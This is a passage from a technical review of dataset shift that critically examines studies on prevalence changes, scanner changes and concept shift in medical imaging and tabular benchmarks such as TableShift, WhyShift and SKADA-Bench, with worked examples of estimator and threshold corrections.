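| Alignment to the original reference set | 59% | 59% |
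| Alignment to a reference set with 10% ill | 84% | 84% |
| Alignment to a reference set with 10% ill, and adjusted threshold | 93% | 93% |

Like BN-adapt, alignment to the original reference set does harm here because it treats the fall in prevalence as part of the scanner's effect. Someone who knows the true prevalence can correct both changes completely by resampling the reference set to that prevalence before alignment, as Roschewitz and colleagues suggest, and adjusting the threshold afterwards. The correction is complete only because the scanner shifts all signals equally. Alignment preserves the ranking of patients, so it could not repair a model like the prostate classifier, which no longer ranked them better than chance.

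The team advises against using UPA automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear. A hospital without outside information on prevalence therefore needs another way to find out what has changed.

### Telling the two changes apart

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the type of shift from unlabelled images. They call a change in the images "covariate shift" and a change in both the images and disease prevalence "mixed shift". Their procedure compares the new images with a labelled reference set, using one test on the classifier's output probabilities and another on general image features from a self-supervised network, which was trained without diagnostic labels.

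1. If neither test finds a significant difference, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs, using a method designed for label shift.
3. Resample the reference set to the estimated prevalence.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, report prevalence shift alone.
5. If it remains, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. In all other cases, report covariate shift alone.

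The two tests complement each other. With 1,000 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the output test detected every change in pneumonia prevalence and 75% of changes in the scanner mix, but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The feature test detected every change in the scanner mix and the proportion of women, but only 65% of changes in prevalence.

Roschewitz and colleagues created all the shifts by resampling existing collections and repeated each test 200 times. The reference sets contained 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal images or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each. New samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, or from 50 to 250 exams. In the version published in 2025, the procedure correctly identified 91% of pure prevalence shifts, 87% of pure covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts with 500 images or 250 exams.

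The next table covers the mixed shifts. Its severities come from the 2025 version, which omits the RSNA X-rays, and its accuracies come from the longer 2024 version, whose settings may differ slightly. EMBED is an American mammography collection, and RETINA combines three public collections of retinal images.

| Dataset | Change in the images | Change in class proportions | Identified as mixed (1,000 images) |
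|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-rays | Patient sex | Pneumonia rate | 97% |
| PadChest | Women from 51% to 25% or 100% | Pneumonia from 4% to 15% | 75% |
| PadChest | One scanner's share from 42% to 75% | Pneumonia from 4% to 15% or 25% | 77% |
| EMBED | Main scanner's share from 79% to 55% or 33% | Two middle breast-density classes from 84% to 100% | 79% |
| RETINA | Largest collection's share from 87% to 60% or 65% | More common class from 78% to 50% | 100% |

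Accuracy averaged 85% across datasets and severities. More images helped, but the procedure still misjudged more than a fifth of the mixed shifts on PadChest and EMBED. On PadChest, the low pneumonia prevalence of 4% may be one reason. A reference set of 2,000 images has only about 80 pneumonia cases, so the procedure has little evidence of what the outputs for sick patients should look like.

These shifts are also milder than a move to a new hospital, because nearly all the test images come from scanners in the reference set and only the mix of scanners changes. By the same argument as for the product reviews, if one scanner's share rises from 42% to 75% within each class, the total variation distance between the old and new class-conditional distributions is at most 0.33. With a new scanner, it could be close to 1. The estimators tested on reviews stayed accurate under moderate changes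 in the product mix but failed when the products switched completely, so results on familiar scanners may not hold for an unfamiliar one.

A more basic weakness is that step 2 assumes the label shift that the later steps are meant to check. At the hospital with the much noisier scanner, for example, prevalence was still 50% but the estimate was 67%. The classifier flags 60% of patients both at that hospital and in a reference set resampled to 67% prevalence, so the outputs match. Because the image features still differ, the procedure reports a mixed shift even though the disease rate has not changed. Finer-grained scores might reveal the mistake, since a new scanner and a new disease rate can change the shape of the score distribution differently.

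The procedure can also make the opposite mistake. If prevalence has changed and the new scanner also distorts the scores, there may be no prevalence at which the outputs match. The procedure would then identify only covariate shift, and the hospital would not correct for the change in class proportions.

The procedure works best when the change in the images hardly affects the classifier's outputs, which seems to have been true of much of the test data. With 250 EMBED exams, the output test detected only 25% of the scanner shifts, and on both chest X-ray datasets it detected fewer than 5% of the sex shifts. In such cases, the outputs the estimator works with change roughly as they would under label shift.

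The team set the true prevalence in each sample, and every run estimated it, but neither version reports how far the estimates were from the true values. The experiments also diagnose the type of shift without testing any corrections. One reviewer of Roschewitz and colleagues' 2025 paper objected that this left the practical value of the diagnosis unproven. The team replied that the wrong correction can make a model substantially worse. That is a good reason to want a diagnosis, but a hospital would also need to know how often acting on this method's diagnosis improves its predictions.

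### Joint shifts that occurred naturally

Of the six experimental studies of medical images discussed here, only the one on shift identification combines the two changes by resampling. Two others, on calibration and on liver disease, use naturally occurring joint shifts. The remaining three either mainly vary the scanner or vary only the disease rate.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* In two of the medical tasks, the scanner, population and prevalence all differ between source and target. One uses chest X-rays from two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the other uses retinal images from several sources. Across the eight tasks, ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were the best calibrated. For single models, calibration was more robust to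 shift when the images used to fit it included a few unrelated ones, such as photographs of textures.

None of the calibration methods adjusts for the new prevalence. Temperature scaling, the simplest of them, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, but correcting for a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% requires subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from that logarithm. Temperature scaling therefore leaves a predicted probability of 50% unchanged, when it should become 10%.

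Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on source data. This is a problem for estimating prevalence with EM, which needs probabilities that are calibrated on the source. But if a classifier were perfectly calibrated on the target, the average of its probabilities would already equal the true prevalence, and EM would only add error. The calibration method and the estimator are therefore best chosen together.

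The liver study shows more directly what happens to decisions. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, trained models on MRI scans from two scanners and tested them on scans from a third. The 460 examinations had known stages of liver scarring, the most severe being cirrhosis. The table gives their main neural network's accuracy in detecting cirrhosis with three ways of setting the threshold. The prevalences in the second row follow from the published case counts.

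| | Scanner A | Scanner B1 | Scanner B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence of cirrhosis | 38% | 61% | 52% |
| Prevalence on the two training scanners | 59% | 43% | 52% |
| Accuracy, standard threshold of 0.5 | 61.8% | 39.1% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy, threshold matched to training prevalence | 54.1% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy, threshold tuned on the new scanner's labels | 64.3% | 73.9% | 71.2% |

At the standard threshold, the network was exactly as accurate as a rule that classifies every patient as free of cirrhosis. If it flagged nobody, an unadjusted count would give a prevalence of zero on all three scanners. The confusion-matrix estimator could not correct this count, because subtracting the expected false positives from zero gives zero or a negative number.

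The matched threshold flags the same share of patients as had cirrhosis in the training data. Like UPA, it assumes that the scanner has changed and the disease rate has not. On B2 the disease rate had barely changed, and accuracy rose by 19 points. On A, the threshold flagged about 59% of patients when only 38% had cirrhosis, and accuracy fell by almost 8 points. On B1 the correction helped, but calling every patient cirrhotic would have been more accurate (61%). The strong result on B2 may also be partly due to the network's design, since the team had used B2 to check earlier versions.

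Thresholds tuned on the new scanner's labels did much better on B1 and slightly better on B2. These results show how much a better threshold could achieve, but they are optimistic because the team chose and scored the thresholds on the same patients. On A, even the tuned threshold beat the "no cirrhosis" rule by only 2.5 points, so most of the problem there was that the network ranked patients poorly.

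A loss of ranking ability also distorts prevalence estimates. On scanner A, the network and a second model had AUCs above 0.80 when A was among the training scanners, and between 0.57 and 0.61 when it was not. Suppose an AUC drops from 0.8 to 0.6, scores follow bell curves and the threshold stays halfway between the two groups. The true positive rate then falls from about 72% to 57%, and the false positive rate rises from about 28% to 43%. At a true prevalence of 38%, the unadjusted count would be 48% and the confusion-matrix estimate 46%, so the correction would remove only a fifth of the error.

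Pritha and colleagues also found that a hidden fault can badly change p(x|y). Their second model, a random forest, used measurements from a cropped image of the liver, and in 115 examinations a software error had left the crop empty. The crop was empty for 37% of patients with cirrhosis and 10% of the others on scanners A and B1, but for none of the patients with cirrhosis and 63% of the others on B2. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn to associate an empty crop with cirrhosis, the opposite of the pattern on B2. Its AUC on B2 was 0.171, far worse than guessing. An estimator that uses error rates from A and B1 would give a higher disease rate when the forest flagged more patients, although on B2 more flagged patients would mean less disease.

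The usual way of testing, with examinations from all three scanners mixed in training and testing, had hidden the error and given the forest an AUC of 0.726 on B2. After the team fixed the software, the AUC was 0.568 with mixed training and 0.519 with B2 held out. To learn how a model will perform on a new scanner, hospitals should therefore ask for results on a scanner that contributed no labelled training data.

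Reducing the differences between scanners did not reliably help. An adversarial network trained to hide the scanner's identity, as in DANN, ordered patients by stage about as well as the original (0.640 against 0.646 on a measure similar to the AUC). The team also tested three pretrained networks on tissue images from four hospitals. Standardising the features within each hospital lowered the average AUC from 0.977 to 0.929 for one network and left another almost unchanged. Differences in disease rates between sites may partly explain these results, as they did for DANN and BN-adapt.

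A few local labels may help more than these corrections. Adding between 5 and 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner to the training data improved the forest, most clearly on A and B1. Local labels also allow a direct estimate of prevalence. If 38% of patients have cirrhosis, a random sample of 100 diagnoses gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, however the scanner changes the images. That would have been enough to detect the 20-point gap in prevalence between scanner A and its training data. For breast cancer screening, where about 2% of images are positive, 100 labels would include only about two cases, so a registry or the programme's own records would be a better source.

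## Tabular records: changes in proportions and conditionals that were not simulated

In most of the benchmarks so far, researchers set the class proportions themselves. Even for the hospital and census records in RLSbench, Garg and colleagues drew the target proportions at random. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, instead divided existing records by a characteristic such as school, disability or poverty, without adjusting the proportions. The class proportions and the records within each class therefore differ between groups as they do in the population.

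TableShift has 15 two-class tasks from health, finance, education and public policy, seven of which are in the table. The last column gives the accuracy lost by XGBoost or LightGBM, two popular methods that combine many decision trees.

| What the classifier predicts | Source | Target | Positive in source | Positive in target | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in tutoring software (ASSISTments) | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 69.5% | 43.7% | 34.5 |
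| Serious late payment on a home-equity loan (HELOC) | Outside credit score above 63 | Score below 63 | 25.5% | 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | People without disabilities | People with disabilities | 22.4% | 63.6% | 14.5 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer stays | 1.2% | 7.5% | 6.0 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Other routes into hospital | Emergency room | 41.6% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
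| High blood lead in children | Better-off families | Families near or below the poverty line | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Rest of the United States | The South | 80.4% | 75.4% | 2.6 |

Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which well-tuned tree models lost accuracy. When there were several plausible ways to divide the records, they chose the one with the largest loss. For sepsis, they first tried dividing by hospital, but accuracy did not fall, so they used length of stay. The losses are therefore larger than a practitioner should expect from a typical change of site or population.

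This selection probably also affected the class proportions. In all 15 tasks, the class that is more common in the source is less common in the target. Classifiers usually recognise the common class better, so a target with fewer examples of it lowers accuracy, while a target with more might have raised accuracy and so not have been selected.

### Accuracy loss and class proportions

Gardner and colleagues measured the change in class proportions as the squared difference between the shares of positives in source and target. Across tasks and models, this measure had a correlation of about 0.7 with the accuracy loss. They found no clear relationship between accuracy loss and their measures of change in p(x) or p(y|x).

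Part of this link is simple arithmetic, because accuracy is an average over the classes. If p(x|y) stays the same and the share of positives moves from q_s to q_t, an unchanged classifier's accuracy changes by

(q_t − q_s)·(TPR − TNR),

where TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 − FPR. Suppose a lender predicts default whenever a borrower's file contains a warning. Half of the borrowers who default have one, and so do 10% of the others. If 20% of borrowers default, the lender is right 82% of the time. If 60% default, accuracy falls to 66%, although defaulters and non-defaulters look exactly as they did before.

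Many of the TableShift models seem to be an extreme case of this. On HELOC, eight of the 12 methods score exactly 74.5% in the source and 43.1% in the target. These are the shares of negatives in the two groups, so a rule that answers "no" for everyone would get the same scores. On childhood lead, all 12 methods match that rule's scores. Such a classifier ignores its inputs, so its drop in accuracy equals the change in prevalence, however much p(x|y) has changed.

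ASSISTments shows the opposite. LightGBM classified 93.6% of the source answers correctly. Even if all its mistakes there had been on students' wrong answers, it would still have recognised 79% of those, and the change in proportions alone would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The actual drop was 34.5 points, so most of it must come from changes within the classes.

The correlation also depends heavily on the four tasks that Gardner and colleagues single out for their large shifts in class proportions (the first three in the table and one on college completion rates). Recomputed from the 15 published tree-model losses and prevalences, the correlation is about 0.6, but it drops to about 0.1 without those four tasks.

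They also report that source accuracy and the change in proportions together explain over 99% of the variation in target accuracy. That figure looks far too high. For XGBoost, an ordinary regression on the published scores explains about 77%. The same fit gives 99% if the variation is measured from zero instead of from the mean, as statistical software often does for regressions without an intercept. This may account for the reported figure, but the paper does not give enough detail to be sure.

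### Correcting for proportions on the same tasks

None of the 19 methods in TableShift received target data, so none could estimate the target proportions. Two were designed to withstand a change in proportions by protecting accuracy on the worst-predicted class or under unfavourable class weights, but they often lowered accuracy in both source and target. On public health insurance, one of them scored 77.6% in source and 36.4% in target, again by always answering "no", while CatBoost, another tree method, scored 81.4% and 69.0%. TableShift tuned every method for source accuracy, which discourages attention to the rarer class and may have defeated the purpose of these two. Their failure is weak evidence about estimators such as EM.

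In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) did try a correction based on unlabelled target records, on six of the tasks. Their method estimates the class proportions from batches of 64 records, reweights the predictions, and averages them with those from before reweighting. It also recalibrates the classifier with a network that accounts for how each column has changed. The table shows the results of replacing this network with two standard calibration methods, measured in macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) in percent.

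| | HELOC | Voting | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of positives (points) | +31 | −5 | +8 |
| No correction | 38.2 | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| Correction with Platt scaling | 61.6 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Correction with isotonic regression | 61.3 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| Correction with their own calibration | 64.5 | 78.6 | 61.7 |

With standard calibration, the correction helped a great deal where the proportions had changed most and made results worse where they had changed little. The hospital examples in the first section would lead one to expect this pattern. Three tasks are too few to confirm it, but the changes in these tasks were already in the data rather than simulated.

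However, the correction looks better on the metrics used than it would on overall accuracy. On childhood lead, it raised the average of the two class accuracies from 50.0% to 69.2%, and macro F1 from 47.9% to 60.9%. At a prevalence of 8%, those two scores imply that the corrected model flagged about 19% of the children and classified about 82% of all children correctly, whereas flagging nobody would have been 92% accurate. A screening programme may still prefer the corrected model because it finds about half of the affected children, but the model's estimate of how many children are affected could be poor.

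### WhyShift and changes in p(y|x)

Gardner and colleagues suspected that the losses class proportions didn't explain came mainly from changes in p(x). Their measure of change in p(y|x) is weak evidence for this, because it compares a network's internal features in source and target without using the target labels. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the labels and reached the opposite conclusion.

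The WhyShift benchmark has five datasets. Three come from the American census and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi journeys. The source and target data usually come from different states or cities. The WhyShift team ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

To split a loss of accuracy into two parts, they used a procedure from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Comparing p(y|x) in source and target makes sense only for inputs that occur in both, so the procedure constructs a shared mix of inputs,

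s(x) ∝ p_s(x)·p_t(x) / [p_s(x) + p_t(x)],

which gives little weight to any input that is rare on either side. A second classifier, trained to distinguish source records from target records, supplies the weights. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Measure accuracy on the source.
2. Weight the source records to match the shared mix and measure again.
3. Do the same with the target records.
4. Measure accuracy on the target without weights.

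The input distribution changes between steps 1 and 2 and between steps 3 and 4, so the procedure attributes those differences to p(x). The input distribution is the same in steps 2 and 3, so any difference between them must come from p(y|x).

Liu and colleagues report in their main results that changes in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of source–target pairs, but their introduction gives 80%. They say these figures cover 169 pairs that each lost more than 8 points. But their natural settings contain only 169 pairs, and at least one of these lost 6.4 points. The exact share is therefore uncertain, though either figure would make changes in p(y|x) the main source of loss in most pairs.

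### Why this does not refute label shift

*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, points out that pure label shift also changes p(y|x). In the lender example, the chance that a borrower without a warning will default rises from 12% to 45%.

Applying the four steps to the lender shows how the procedure treats this case.

| Inputs | p(y\|x) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 82.0% |
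| Shared mix | Source | 80.0% |
| Shared mix | Target | 62.7% |
| Target | Target | 66.0% |

The change in p(y|x) accounts for a loss of 17 points, slightly more than the total loss of 16, and the two changes in inputs add up to a small gain. The procedure therefore attributes the whole loss to p(y|x), although the shift is exactly the one that BBSE and EM can correct. A practitioner can't tell from the WhyShift percentages alone whether those estimators would work.

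Labelled records from both sides would allow a better test. Under pure label shift, the odds of the positive class change by the same factor for every input. In the lender example, the odds of default rise sixfold both with and without a warning. If the factor varies between groups of people by more than chance would explain, p(x|y) has changed. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

One of their case studies suggests a change within the classes. A model trained to predict high incomes in California lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and the team attributed 89% of the loss to a change in p(y|x). They suspected that language mattered and added a column for English proficiency. The loss shrank to about 2 points, while accuracy in California hardly changed. The column would be unlikely to help so much only in Puerto Rico if the people in each income group were alike in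 both places. Within each group, the mix of English and Spanish speakers probably differs between the two places, much like the hidden subgroups in the review experiment. The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

### What an estimator can miss

The extreme case is a change in p(y|x) with no change in p(x), as in the experiment that redefined a positive review. This can happen even when the label's definition stays the same. Suppose the same jobs and qualifications bring lower pay in a new region, but its workers have the same mix of jobs and qualifications as those in the source region. The confusion-matrix estimator and EM with a calibrated classifier then both return the source proportion of high earners, however much lower the true proportion is.

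The same limit applies to software that monitors deployed models without labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a monitor for TabPFN and TabICL, two models pretrained on millions of artificial tables that take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. The monitor briefly trains a model's final layers to give different predictions from the original model on new records while staying correct on labelled source records. The monitor raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. Across 14 datasets, it detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 alternatives and raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones. However, it could not detect a change in p(y|x) alone.

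Measuring a change in p(y|x) is also difficult when source and target barely overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual definition does not work for inputs that occur in only one of the two. In HELOC, every source applicant has a credit score above 63 and every target applicant has one below it, so no input occurs in both groups if the score is among the model's inputs. The total variation distance within each class is then 1, and the shift is "relaxed" only if the classifier's features remove most of that difference.

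In WhyShift, methods for unbalanced classes performed about as well as plain XGBoost, and no method ranked consistently high across the seven main settings. Labelled target data helped more than better algorithms did. For Puerto Rico, WhyShift searched for the groups in which p(y|x) had changed most, and these included college-educated people in business and education jobs. Adding 250 labelled records from these groups to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. The search needs some labelled target records, so it suits someone who can collect labels in two rounds.

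Newer models still have this problem. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of TabPFN on datasets from TableShift and WhyShift. They found it vulnerable to changes in p(y|x) and biased towards common classes, and recommend it mainly for small, balanced datasets in which only p(x) changes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version of TabPFN pretrained on simulated drift, but it did not close the gap between source and target accuracy and made results worse on three datasets.

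### Adaptation methods with realistic tuning

Neither TableShift nor WhyShift compares methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled target data. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 such methods on four simulated shifts and eight real datasets of images, text, brain signals and tables. Most of the methods are older ones that do not train a neural network.

In SKADA-Bench, "reweighting" means giving source examples different weights in training, rather than adjusting a finished classifier's probabilities. Six of the seven reweighting methods choose weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs, as covariate shift requires. Only MMDTarS estimates weights for a change in class proportions. Mapping methods move the source examples to where the target examples lie. The table gives accuracy in percent on two of the simulated shifts.

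| | Class proportions change | Appearance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85 | 66 |
| Six methods that weight by inputs | 83–86 | 64–71 |
| MMDTarS | 86 | 64 |
| Six mapping methods | 57–73 | 76–82 |
| Trained on labelled target data | 93 | 82 |

Reweighting was safe when the proportions changed, but it gained at most one point. Mapping nearly matched training on target labels when appearance changed, but it seriously hurt performance when the proportions changed, for the same reason that aligning overall features does. The simulations do not combine the two changes, so they cannot show whether mapping would help or hurt overall when both occur.

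On real data, most reweighting methods stayed close to the source-only classifier. Lalou and colleagues suggest that some inputs occurred in only one domain, and that tuning then often favoured nearly equal weights. On the two tabular datasets, MMDTarS scored 74% for mushrooms and 91% for phishing websites, compared with 72% and 91% without adaptation. One mapping method reached 85% on mushrooms, but the best result on phishing was 92%.

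The team tuned every method without target labels, which most earlier comparisons had not done. The most reliable criterion was circular validation, which adapts a model to the target data, uses it to label that data, then adapts back to the source and checks how many of the original source labels are recovered. Its scores correlated with target accuracy at 0.71, while three of the other criteria showed almost no correlation. Some methods lost up to 10% in accuracy compared with tuning on target labels. The results are still slightly optimistic, because the team used target accuracy on the real datasets to choose the criterion for each method.

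Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear methods as safe defaults when the type of shift is unknown. But LinOT, the linear mapping that did best among these on real data, fell from 85% to 73% in the simulation where only the class proportions changed. It is therefore not a safe default for someone who expects a large change in prevalence.
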